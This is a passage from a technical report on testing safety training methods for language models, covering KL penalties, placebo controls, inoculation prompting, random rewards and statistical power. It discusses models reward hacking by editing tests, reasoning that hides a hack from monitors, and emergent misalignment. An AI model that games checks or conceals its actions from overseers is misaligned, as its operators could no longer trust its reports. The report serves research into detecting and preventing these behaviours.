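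UK AISI's favored explanation is that these hacks are simple enough to carry out without reasoning about them. The reward would then not push the reasoning toward describing the hack, while the KL penalty would pull it back toward the reference model's habit of discussing honest solutions. Consistent with this, applying the penalty only to the final output roughly halved the unfaithfulness. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the loss, so its size alone would not have alerted developers to the problem. The result is awkward because developers use KL penalties partly to keep a model's text readable.

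The tasks were narrow, and the same three hacks worked on all of them. UK AISI does not know whether leading companies use such a penalty in training. The experiment compared a coefficient of 0.02 with zero and did not test the strengths in between. A developer who tests a range of KL penalty strengths should track how often the reasoning matches the actions at each strength, as well as the divergence and the task score.

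### When the curve turns

If a stronger intervention gives less of the claimed effect, the tester should first repeat the runs on either side of the turn with new seeds. If the turn remains, these questions separate the likely causes:

1. Does the update change with strength as the formula predicts? The tester computes the advantages, gradients and weight updates on one stored batch at each strength. If they are in the wrong order or don't change at all, the cause is a bug or a cancellation like the one in the group-relative advantage.
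2. Does the measurement still work at high strengths? The tester reads some outputs, counts those without a valid score and tries a second benchmark. Bas and Novak's scoring left out refusals and answers that the judge could not score clearly, so the average at a high strength may describe a different set of answers from the average at a low one.
3. Do coherence or general ability start to fall at about the same strength? If so, the intervention has probably left its usable range. The developer should lower λ_max and sweep the remaining range in finer steps.
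4. Does the turn survive all of these checks? Then the theory is probably wrong or incomplete. For example, a stronger penalty may push the model toward a kind of cheating that the monitor misses.

In the study by Tang and colleagues, Llama's attack success rose from 14.5% to 22.0%, and the published results don't fully explain why. Coherence did not decline, which counts against the explanation that the coefficient exceeded its range. The researchers checked some of the judges' labels by hand, which makes a serious measurement failure less likely. But each coefficient had only one run, so the rise could still be chance. New runs at coefficients of 2.25 and 3 would be the easiest way to find out.

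## Replacing the active ingredient with an inert one

An intervention can pass all the tests described so far and still work because of a side effect, such as noisier rewards or an unusual prompt, instead of its stated mechanism. A placebo test can reveal this by replacing the ingredient that supposedly produces the benefit with an inert one, keeping everything else the same and training again. If the benefit remains, the stated explanation is wrong or incomplete. Because this can happen even when the code is correct, the placebo is the main test for conceptual errors.

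A run at zero strength can't take the placebo's place, because it removes the ingredient together with all its side effects. The tester needs at least three runs: ordinary training, the intervention and the placebo. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, use a measure that puts such runs on one scale:

suppression = (trait after ordinary training − trait after the method) ÷ (trait after ordinary training − trait before training).

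Suppose ordinary training raises the share of a model's answers that show an unwanted trait from 5% to 80%. With the intervention, the share rises only to 20%, and with the placebo it rises to 50%. Suppression, the fraction of the ordinary increase that is prevented, is 60/75 = 0.8 for the intervention and 30/75 = 0.4 for the placebo, so half of the benefit doesn't depend on the ingredient. A strict relation would require the placebo's suppression to be zero. A more practical one requires the intervention to beat the placebo by a margin that the developer chose in advance.

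| Intervention | Placebo | What the placebo keeps | What it removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special training prompt | Irrelevant prompt | A fixed text that is present in training and absent afterwards | The request for a particular behavior |
| Steering vector or add-on weights | Random direction of the same size | The size of the disturbance | The trait that the direction carries |
| Penalty from a monitor | Harm scores shuffled among responses | The number and size of the penalties | The link between penalty and behavior |
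| Reward | Random reward | The amount of training and the noise in the updates | Any information about which responses are good |

Shuffling the gated penalty means giving it to a randomly chosen member of the group. In the earlier group of four, where B passes by editing the tests, a penalty of 0.5 on B gives mean-centred advantages of +0.625 for A, +0.125 for B and −0.375 for C and D. With shuffling, the advantages average +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, exactly as without a penalty. (If the code divides by the standard deviation, they average about ±0.93 instead of ±1.) The number of penalties and the drop in average reward stay the same in the logs. If the model also edits the tests less often after this run, the reduction did not come from targeting the penalty at test editing.

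A random direction works as a placebo because it is nearly orthogonal to the real one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the two is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Researchers have used placebos to examine inoculation prompting more closely than any other safety intervention. Two teams introduced it in October 2025 in papers that share a main title. The method is for training examples that show a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, such as working code that also cheats. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds to each example an instruction to show the unwanted trait. After training, the developer drops the instruction, and the model should then show only the wanted trait.

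*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model in general. The arithmetic of the loss supports this idea. For a single token with probability p, the loss −log p pushes the token's logit up with a gradient of size 1 − p. In a hypothetical case where a model would open its answer with a Spanish word 2% of the time, one Spanish example produces a gradient of size 0.98. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised that probability to 95%, the size is only 0.05.

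Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They then tested the model on unrelated questions. When the training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the training included an instruction to capitalize instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

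They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehavior on three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. Riché, Tan and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and coworkers later found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning.

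Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four settings, usually with at least five seeds:

- code that passes only the visible test;
- restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating;
- mathematics answers that always agree with the user;
- persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit.

In all four, suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behavior without much loss of the wanted skill.

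Both teams included placebos. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment with a prompt telling the model that its code often has a subtle error. Their placebo kept the prompt's opening and closing sentences but replaced the one about errors with a remark that users often ask for code, and it did not reduce emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#", which did much worse than the real ones. For the reviews, they asked the model to favor the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size instead of ambiance, which also did much worse.

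### Stronger elicitation, better inoculation

If inoculation works by making the trait expected, a prompt that brings out the trait more strongly before training should suppress it better afterwards. Wichers and colleagues measured both effects for each of their prompts, including neutral and unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 both for agreeing with the user and for reward hacking by Mixtral. A developer can use this correlation to choose a prompt by testing several candidates on the starting model, without any training.

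How strongly a prompt elicits cheating before training does not always predict how well it inoculates. No instruction made the base model Qwen 2 cheat before training, probably because it had never learned to follow instructions. Yet training with two of the four inoculation prompts made it a better programmer than it was at the start, even though all of the training solutions cheated. A worked example of cheating did not make Mixtral cheat, but it inoculated the model well. Small changes in wording also mattered, with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" working much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

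A prompt can also elicit too much. If it already makes the model produce exactly what the training data contain, the loss starts near its minimum, and the model learns neither the unwanted trait nor the wanted one. The unwanted trait stays low, as it would with a learning rate of zero, so a tester has to confirm that the model learned the wanted trait before counting the result as a success.

### What irrelevant prompts did in seven setups

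Riché and Warncke (2026) gave inoculation prompting a much harder placebo test in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They were concerned that if every training example contains the same sentence, whatever it says, the model may learn to show all its new traits only when that sentence is present. They call this conditionalization. A trait is conditionalized to a pattern if the fine-tuned model expresses it much more strongly with the pattern than under varied prompts without it. Since inoculation removes the training prompt before evaluation, conditionalization would look just like successful suppression.

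Riché and Warncke repeated seven setups from the two original papers. Their placebos included facts such as "Honey never spoils" and personas such as a perfume designer in New York. They confirmed that these prompts did not elicit the traits before training. They also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that the request stayed the same but the model had no fixed wording to rely on. (For small datasets, they used each rephrasing at most twice.)

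| Setup | Irrelevant prompts | Fixed inoculation prompt | Many rephrasings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Suppressed some traits partly or fully | Suppressed both traits | Restored most of the wanted trait; the unwanted one rose slightly |
| Spanish and capitals | No suppression; traits spread more on new questions | Suppressed both traits | Restored the wanted trait, but the unwanted one rose too |
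| Bad medical advice | One prompt partly suppressed broad misalignment | Suppressed both traits | Restored most of the narrow trait; little suppression remained |
| Insecure code | One prompt clearly suppressed broad misalignment | One of two prompts worked | Suppression disappeared |
| Reward hacking | Moderate suppression of broad misalignment | Both prompts suppressed it | Most of the suppression disappeared |
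| Python problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive Reddit replies | Reduced toxicity | Reduced toxicity most, on average | Reduced toxicity; wanted trait inconclusive |

In some experiments an irrelevant prompt did as well as the inoculation prompt, but it usually did much less. Which traits it affected was unpredictable. In the Spanish and capitals setup, the effect was the opposite of what conditionalization predicts, and when the evaluation used problems like those in the training data, there was no effect.

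An experiment can show an apparent safety benefit without any safety intervention if the system prompt changes between training and evaluation, even when both prompts are neutral. Models trained on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt and evaluated with "You are a helpful assistant" showed less emergent misalignment than models trained and evaluated with the second prompt.

The results with rephrasings are harder to interpret. If varied wording restores the wanted trait, conditionalization to the fixed wording was probably suppressing it. But varied wording may also weaken genuine inoculation, for instance by making the model slower to learn the link between the request and the trait. The unwanted trait would then return for a different reason, and Riché and Warncke say they can't tell how much each cause contributes.

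Each point in Riché and Warncke's plots comes from a single seed, and the models were fairly weak, so a difference between two irrelevant prompts could be chance. The Reddit replication also had a higher baseline, with the untrained model scoring about 0.32 for persuasiveness, compared with about 0.08 in Wichers and colleagues' work. Riché and Warncke conclude that when inoculation works well, most of the effect is genuine, but an unknown part, which depends on the setup, is not.

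### Evidence that the request itself matters

Tan and colleagues found that without the training prompt, their inoculated models kept the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code, but lost most of the broad misbehavior. A pure placebo effect doesn't explain this difference, because an irrelevant sentence acting as a placebo would make everything the model had learned depend on the prompt, including the narrow behavior.

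However, broad misbehavior is only a by-product of the narrow training. A reply under Riché and Warncke's post suggests that conditionalization may weaken by-products first and the directly trained behavior last. Riché, Tan and colleagues make the related point that any technique that limits generalization looks good when comparing a narrow wanted trait with a broad unwanted one. A fairer test uses two traits that are equally present in every training answer, but the evidence from such tests conflicts. The capitals instruction left Spanish intact in Tan and colleagues' test, while fixed prompts suppressed both traits in Riché and Warncke's replication.

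Inoculation adapters allow a cleaner placebo. An adapter is a small set of add-on weights, and this method replaces the prompt with one:

1. The developer trains an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. The developer attaches it, frozen, while a second adapter learns from the mixed data.
3. The developer discards the first adapter and deploys the second.

Riché, Tan and colleagues compared the real adapter with two placebos across nine setups. An adapter with random weights, scaled to the same size, made no difference compared with ordinary training. An adapter that had learned an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals, suppressed both the unwanted trait and the wanted one in several setups, but significantly less than the real adapter did.

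A tester who had run only the random adapter would have concluded that only the targeted trait mattered. The trained but irrelevant adapter suggests that some of the suppression comes from attaching any adapter with a recognizable effect, perhaps because the model makes its new traits depend on that adapter. The difference in suppression between the real and irrelevant adapters is therefore the better estimate of the targeted trait's contribution.

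In three setups, prompts could not bring out the unwanted trait: one model had never learned the cipher in question, another refused to write hate speech, and a third was a base model that followed instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these setups, and adapters were among the best. This fits the explanation that the trait has to be present during training, regardless of what produces it. Averaged over all nine setups, adapters gave a better tradeoff between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the confidence intervals were wide.

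If a trait has become conditional on a prompt, similar prompts should bring it back. After inoculation prompting, models did misbehave more under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), copied its sentence structure or shared its keywords. The basic adapter caused no such leaks in the three setups tested, although gated versions caused some. A developer who evaluates an inoculated model only under its standard prompt would miss these leaks.

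Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tried to keep the selective effect while reducing the conditional one. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a few clean examples that show only the wanted trait. These make up 5% of the data but are repeated until they fill 25% of training, and they receive varied ordinary prompts. All other examples receive the inoculation prompt. The model showed less of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts than with standard inoculation, and it kept more of the wanted trait.

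Showing clean examples five times as often might have been enough to produce the gain. The researchers therefore trained a control with the same examples, repetition and amount of training, but gave the clean examples the inoculation prompt too. On both measures, the control beat standard inoculation and the stratified version beat the control. So repetition explains part of the gain and the choice of prompts explains the rest, at least on average over six setups with three seeds each. The method depends on the developer's ability to find clean examples. Leakage rose substantially when mixed examples got into the clean set, while clean examples that wrongly received the inoculation prompt did little harm.

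### When random rewards work almost as well as correct ones

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a placebo reward in reinforcement learning, though they measured mathematical ability rather than safety. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Correct rewards raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points. The placebo, a reward given by coin toss, raised it by 21.4 points, almost three quarters as much. Rewarding the model for matching a wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the format of the answer raised it by 13.8.

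Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

A random reward carries no information about which response is right, and the updates it causes average out to zero before clipping. But each update is far from zero. If a fair coin flip sets the reward for each of the 16 responses in a group, all 16 get the same reward, and so cause no update, in only about one group in 33,000. Almost every group therefore changes the weights. The dispute is about why these updates helped.

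The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for a 2026 conference attributes the gains to clipping in GRPO, which creates a bias toward whatever the model already prefers. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% stops gaining at 1.2%, while a token at 85% can never reach its limit of 102%. Common habits can therefore grow more than rare ones. In this case, the habit was writing solutions in the style of Python code without running it. Qwen2.5-Math already did this often, and its code-style solutions tended to be more accurate.

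Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often rose when they switched clipping off and sometimes fell with it on. They argue that clipping mainly makes the model's output less varied, which can help or hurt.

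Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 benchmark during training. They gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any problem from a benchmark newer than both models. Random rewards might therefore only make it easier for Qwen to retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also pursues this hypothesis.

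Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability.

They also found that the baseline had been too low. Qwen's base model did much worse when its input was wrapped in the official chat format, which it had not learned to use. Much of the apparent progress under reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without the format. A baseline that is too low inflates the measured effect of every reward, including the correct one.

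Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards harm strong models less. If n of G responses are correct, rewarding by coin toss reduces the total advantage of the correct responses by n(G − n)/G on average, compared with accurate rewards. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. It is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so the formula alone doesn't explain why weak models gain less. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models, more of the loss comes from correct responses that go unrewarded than from incorrect ones that get rewarded.

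Chen and colleagues report that a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model improved when trained with random rewards. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded. A smaller and weaker Qwen-Math model showed no similar gains, although it may also have been trained on the benchmark. This suggests that contamination alone doesn't produce the gains. It could still contribute, since the researchers also found signs of MATH-500 contamination in the models used to make the distilled Llama.

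### Identical responses, identical rewards, different results

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the responses it learns from. They used two checkpoints, or saved versions, of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality text. They generated a set of responses with each checkpoint and gave each response a random reward. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, so that they could compare the two on the same responses and rewards. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs, with accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points.

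| Author of the responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

Both models saw the same responses, so a difference between the models, not the accuracy of the responses, must explain why the later checkpoint gained more. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoint already has abilities it doesn't use reliably, and that random updates sometimes bring them out. Similar gains occurred on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized answers can't be the whole explanation.

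The average gains can depend heavily on a single run. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points. Without it, the mean gain of the other 15 runs in its row is only about 0.4 points, calculated from the published figures. The later checkpoint's gain on its own responses depends less on one run, and is still about 11.7 points without the best one. Wu and colleagues described random-reward training on clean problems as unstable and unreliable. These results are partly consistent with that description, since most runs gain little and a few gain a great deal.

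Mao and colleagues put placebos in the prompts as well, replacing the mathematics questions with random tokens but keeping the instruction to solve a problem, show the reasoning and give a number. Trained on these prompts with random rewards, a later OLMo-2 checkpoint improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy on real problems. When the entire prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. A meaningless question was therefore not an inert input when the instruction around it still specified the kind of task.

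*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination probably accounts for much of the gain on MATH-500. Clipping seems unnecessary, since there were gains without it.

### What this means for safety rewards

These experiments show that a large improvement after training with a reward is weak evidence that the reward caused it. Suppose a developer rewards answers that a judge considers honest, and an honesty benchmark rises by 20 points. The model may already have been honest most of the time, and almost any further training might have made it more consistently so. If random rewards raise the benchmark by 15 points, the judge's verdicts account for only about 5 of the 20. None of the experiments used a safety reward, so they don't show that random rewards make a model honest or stop it from cheating.

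A reward that only strengthens a model's existing habits won't correct dishonesty in situations where the model is usually dishonest, and the benefit may disappear when the developer applies the same reward to another model. This report proposes testing safety interventions with a random-reward run. The cited studies haven't tried this, but it needs no new data and only a small change to the code.

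A fair coin can be a poor random reward because it can produce updates more often than the real judge does. If the judge approves 90% of answers, and its verdicts within a group are independent, about 19% of groups of 16 get 16 approvals and produce no update. With a fair coin, practically every group produces one, so the placebo run would contain more noise than the real run. Shuffling the judge's verdicts among the responses to the same prompt avoids this. It preserves the number of approvals in each group and the size of the advantages, and removes only the link between a verdict and its response.

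### Choosing a placebo that is really inert

A placebo should change only the part of the intervention that the developer claims makes it work. If the developer claims that a prompt works because it includes a request to cheat, the placebo should match the prompt's length, position and style but leave out that request. The placebo by Tan and colleagues is a good model because it changed only the sentence about errors in the code. A placebo that states a fact about honey differs from the real prompt in many ways, so a difference in results would be harder to interpret.

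Whether a text is inert depends on the setting. Wichers and colleagues used "Answer in English" as an unrelated instruction in an experiment on agreeing with the user. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, the same instruction would not be inert, because answering in English is the opposite of the unwanted trait. Testers can catch such cases by measuring, before training, whether the placebo changes the traits in question. The same check works for a random direction or an irrelevant adapter.

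A placebo that passes this check can still have an effect during training. Riché and Warncke's irrelevant prompts brought out no traits before training, but training with them still suppressed some. To test whether conditionalization is responsible, the tester can evaluate the placebo model with and without its training prompt. If the unwanted trait appears in 70% of answers with the sentence about honey and 30% without it, the model has learned the trait and tied it to the sentence. If the rate is 30% both times, the placebo has hindered learning in some other way.

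The evaluation prompt should also be equally unfamiliar to every model. If the baseline is trained and tested under one prompt, while the inoculated model is trained under another, only the inoculated model sees a new prompt at test time. Riché and Warncke recommend three separate prompts: one for training the baseline, one for training with the intervention, and one for evaluating both. Because individual irrelevant prompts had such different effects, choosing several placebos before training and reporting all of them is safer than relying on one.

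### Why one model family is not enough

A developer who tested random rewards only on Llama would have found the placebo inert, while testing only on Qwen2.5-Math might have led them to conclude that correct answers hardly matter. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues advise researchers to validate methods on diverse models. Few researchers do this, and of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

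The effects of inoculation also vary between models. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its use of capitals, but this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B. Results can even reverse at different points in one model's training. The two OLMo-2 checkpoints that responded so differently to the same random rewards differed by only 0.13% in the amount of text they had been trained on. Across twelve checkpoints from that later stage, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

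A second model is most useful if it was trained on different data, because two Qwen models may share tendencies and leaked benchmarks. The tester should run the placebo on each model instead of assuming that one model's result applies to the others, and should evaluate all of them on problems written after the newest model's training cutoff.

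## How much a pass or a failure tells you

A relation can fail because one run had an unlucky seed, even when the intervention works, and it can hold because the test was too weak to detect a fault. Before trusting a set of tests, a developer therefore needs to know how often it raises false alarms and how often it catches real faults.

### Exact checks, rounding and chance

The relations in the earlier sections need three different standards of agreement.

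| Kind of check | Example | Standard | Likely cause of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | A closed gate leaves the reward unchanged | Identical numbers | A bug in the code or in the test |
| Up to rounding | Scoring a batch at once or one response at a time gives equal rewards | A difference no larger than normal rounding | A bug, if the difference is well above rounding |
| On average over seeds | The penalty beats its placebo | A statistical test on several runs | A fault or chance |

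Choosing a tolerance for rounding is harder than it looks. One check in Gwardys's library torchtest2 replaces one sample in a batch and requires the outputs for the others to stay the same. It found a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used library timm. The classifier's outputs for an image differed by up to 0.01 depending on whether the image was alone or in a batch of four. For a comparable classifier, the difference was at most a ten-millionth.

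Gwardys planted a fault in the language model DistilBERT that mixed samples together, and it changed the outputs by only 2.5 millionths. A healthy image model changed by 170 millionths of its output scale because the graphics card was using a fast, low-precision mode. No single tolerance could catch the fault and also pass the healthy model. Gwardys made the library repeat a suspicious check at higher precision, which removed the false alarm. However, three planted mixing faults that had previously failed the check then produced only a warning or passed.

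Widening the gap between the errors caused by faults and those caused by rounding is usually better than adjusting the tolerance. A harm score of 50 makes a leaking gate obvious, and running small tests in 64-bit arithmetic makes rounding errors tiny. If neither is possible, the tester can measure normal rounding error on a trusted version, as *TTrace* does.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

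Relations about trained models usually hold only on average, so the tester needs enough runs to separate an effect from chance. For two groups of runs, the usual approximation is

runs per group = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ Δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference to detect. The constant 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is called the power of the test.

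Suppose that the share of responses that edit the tests varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the developer wants to detect a fall of 5 points. The formula gives 10.05, so the comparison needs about 11 runs with the penalty and 11 without.

Published measurements suggest that noise of 4 points between seeds is realistic for some kinds of training. *What Broke & Why* measured about 5 points in reinforcement learning. With that much noise, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per group, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found about 4.4 points when fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that it tested. But the noise depends on what is measured. Across the same three seeds in that paper, accuracy varied, while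 the model reasoned in Greek every time, as intended. Testing a relation about the language of the reasoning would need far fewer runs than testing one about accuracy.

Developers therefore have to measure σ for their own set-up. *What Broke & Why* warns that fluctuations from step to step within one run, or between the questions of one benchmark, don't show how much a new seed would change the result. A standard deviation estimated from three seeds is also very uncertain. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

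### Pairing the runs

Some of the variation between seeds affects both versions of a run equally. If the run with the penalty and the run without it share a seed, the starting weights and the order of the data, the tester can subtract one result from the other, and the shared luck cancels. The standard deviation of the difference is

σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. With σ at 4, the value is 5.7 points for unrelated runs and 2.8 points when ρ is 0.75.

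In the illustration, the same approximation then gives only 3 pairs. That is too few, because with so few runs the tester has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data. A t-test, which accounts for this, has only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference with 3 pairs and about 84% with 5. Five pairs take 10 runs instead of 22.

The saving depends on the correlation between paired runs, and sharing a seed doesn't guarantee that they're correlated. In reinforcement learning, the first update that differs between two runs changes the responses the model samples next, so the runs may soon have little in common. With no correlation, 5 pairs would detect the 5-point difference only about a third of the time. A few pilot pairs give a rough estimate of the correlation, ρ.

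Some tests also need a minimum number of pairs. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) used five pairs of runs with matching seeds for each comparison and tested whether the differences went in the expected direction. If a fault has no effect, each difference is equally likely to go either way, so all five go the expected way 1 time in 32, or 3.1%. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 16, or about 6.3%, which is above the 5% level. A tester who doesn't know the direction in advance needs six pairs.

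### Showing that two runs are the same

Many claims include a part that should not change, such as general ability under a safety penalty. With few runs, almost no difference between runs with and without the penalty will be statistically significant, so the absence of a significant difference does not show that the penalty did not affect ability.

Suppose three runs with the penalty score 3 points lower on average than three runs without it, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 12.

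An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter, and passes if the data rule out anything bigger, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points and σ of 4 points, an 80% chance of passing takes about 11 runs per group if the true difference is zero and 22 if it is 2 points. With a margin of 2 points and no true difference, it takes 69. Correcting for small samples raises each number slightly.

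Jahan and colleagues' benchmark shows how easy it is to adopt the weaker standard. They needed examples of correct training, so they changed the seed, the data order or other settings that should not matter, and kept each variant that their test did not flag. The test flags a variant only if all five pairs go the same way. If a harmful variant does worse in 80% of pairs, all five will agree only 33% of the time, so about two thirds of such variants would count as correct. The researchers also ran the test on pairs of clean runs, which is good practice, but this estimates its false alarm rate, not how many harmful variants it misses.

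### False alarms across many relations

Twenty independent relations, each tested at the 5% level, have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. Relations that share a baseline run are not independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then usually lower, but false alarms come in clusters because one unrepresentative baseline run can make several relations fail together.

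Testing each of the twenty relations at 0.25% brings the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5%. In the illustration with unpaired runs, this raises the number of seeds needed from 11 to 20 per group. The tester can instead repeat every failed relation with new seeds and count only those that fail twice. This also brings the overall rate to about 5%, but it lowers the power for each relation from 80% to 64%. Exact checks don't count toward the twenty because they can't fail by chance, which is another reason to test as much as possible on rewards and gradients.

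If a sweep has one run at each of five strengths and strength has no effect, the runs fall into the claimed order by chance 1 time in 120, so a perfect ordering is fairly strong evidence for the claim. An imperfect ordering is only weak evidence against it, because noise can easily swap neighboring runs. If each step up lowers cheating by 2 points and σ is 4, any given pair of neighbors comes out in the wrong order 36% of the time. Fitting a straight line uses all the runs at once, and with three runs at each of the five strengths, it detects this trend about 86% of the time in a one-sided test.

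The same arithmetic applies to the late 7.5-point rise in Llama's attack success under preventative steering. Nobody has published the variation between seeds for that set-up. If the standard deviation were 4 points, two runs with the same true value would differ by at least 7.5 points about 18% of the time, and more often when one of them is the lowest of thirteen results.

### Planting faults on purpose

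A suite can avoid false alarms and still miss faults, for example by always passing. Mutation testing measures how well a suite finds faults. It plants faults in working code, one at a time, and runs the suite on each faulty copy, called a mutant. The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it catches.

For a safety intervention, the planted faults should include the mistakes that would invalidate the claim. The results in the table follow from the relations in earlier sections, not from an experiment.

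| Planted fault | A test that catches it | Tests that miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip the sign of the gated penalty | Raising the strength must not raise the reward | Zero strength, closed gate, opposite strengths |
| Ignore the gate | A closed gate must remove the effect of the harm score | Zero strength, rising strength, opposite strengths |
| Shift the token mask by one position | Replacing a token's label outside the intended mask must leave the loss unchanged | Every test of the reward function |
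| Drop a dataset | The expected number of its examples must appear in the batches | Every test on a fixed batch |
| Detach a penalty in the loss from the gradient | Two strengths must give different gradients | Every test of the loss value |

Detaching a quantity makes automatic differentiation treat it as a constant. A detached penalty still appears in the loss and the logs but no longer affects the weights.

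A surviving mutant usually means the suite is missing a relation, but some mutants cannot be caught because they change nothing that matters. For example, adding 0.1 to every harm score changes the rewards, but with mean-centred advantages and a shared gate it leaves every update the same. Such equivalent mutants should not count against the suite.

The tester should also run the suite on the unchanged code and count only the new alarms. Gwardys found that an older set of checks failed on 61% of mutants but also on 18% of the healthy models. Excluding the alarms already raised on the healthy models left a detection rate of 44%. For faults that show up only after training, *Deep4ge* (2026) compares repeated runs of the faulty and correct programs. It counts a fault as caught only if the difference is statistically significant and at least medium-sized.

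### What studies of planted faults have found

*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of metamorphic relations on neural-network training. It covered two programs. One recognized handwritten digits with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, and the other sorted color photographs into ten classes with a deep network called a ResNet. An automatic tool created mutants of the programs by changing single lines of code, and the researchers discarded those that crashed, had no effect or only altered settings such as the learning rate.

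For the digit program, the relations included shuffling the pixels the same way in every image, which must not change any result. For the ResNet, they swapped the color channels or rotated all the images, retrained the network and checked that the test loss followed nearly the same curve. Two other relations needed no retraining. Because the program itself rescales each image's brightness, normalizing a test image or multiplying it by a constant beforehand must make no difference.

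The relations caught 20 of 28 planted faults, or 71%. They caught all 12 in the digit program and 8 of the 16 in the ResNet. The overall rate is somewhat inflated, because the 12 were really 6 faults, each counted under two versions of the classifier, and all 6 made the program read the labels from the wrong column. Counting each fault once gives 14 of 22, or 64%.

One of the faults the relations caught closely resembles a broken safety intervention. It subtracted a penalty on large weights from the loss instead of adding it. The relations missed all four faults that changed the network's architecture, probably because a network with a few extra channels still treats rotated images much like the originals. Both relations that require retraining missed one fault, but the two that take less compute caught it.

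The thresholds left little room for error. The researchers judged the retraining relations by how far the loss curves spread apart, with a threshold of 9. Two of the faults were caught at a spread of 9.1, and the correct ResNet program reached 4.8 on the same collection of photographs. The experiments ran on ordinary processors because fixing the seed did not make runs repeatable on a graphics card, and they took 163 days of computing even with a tenth of the data.

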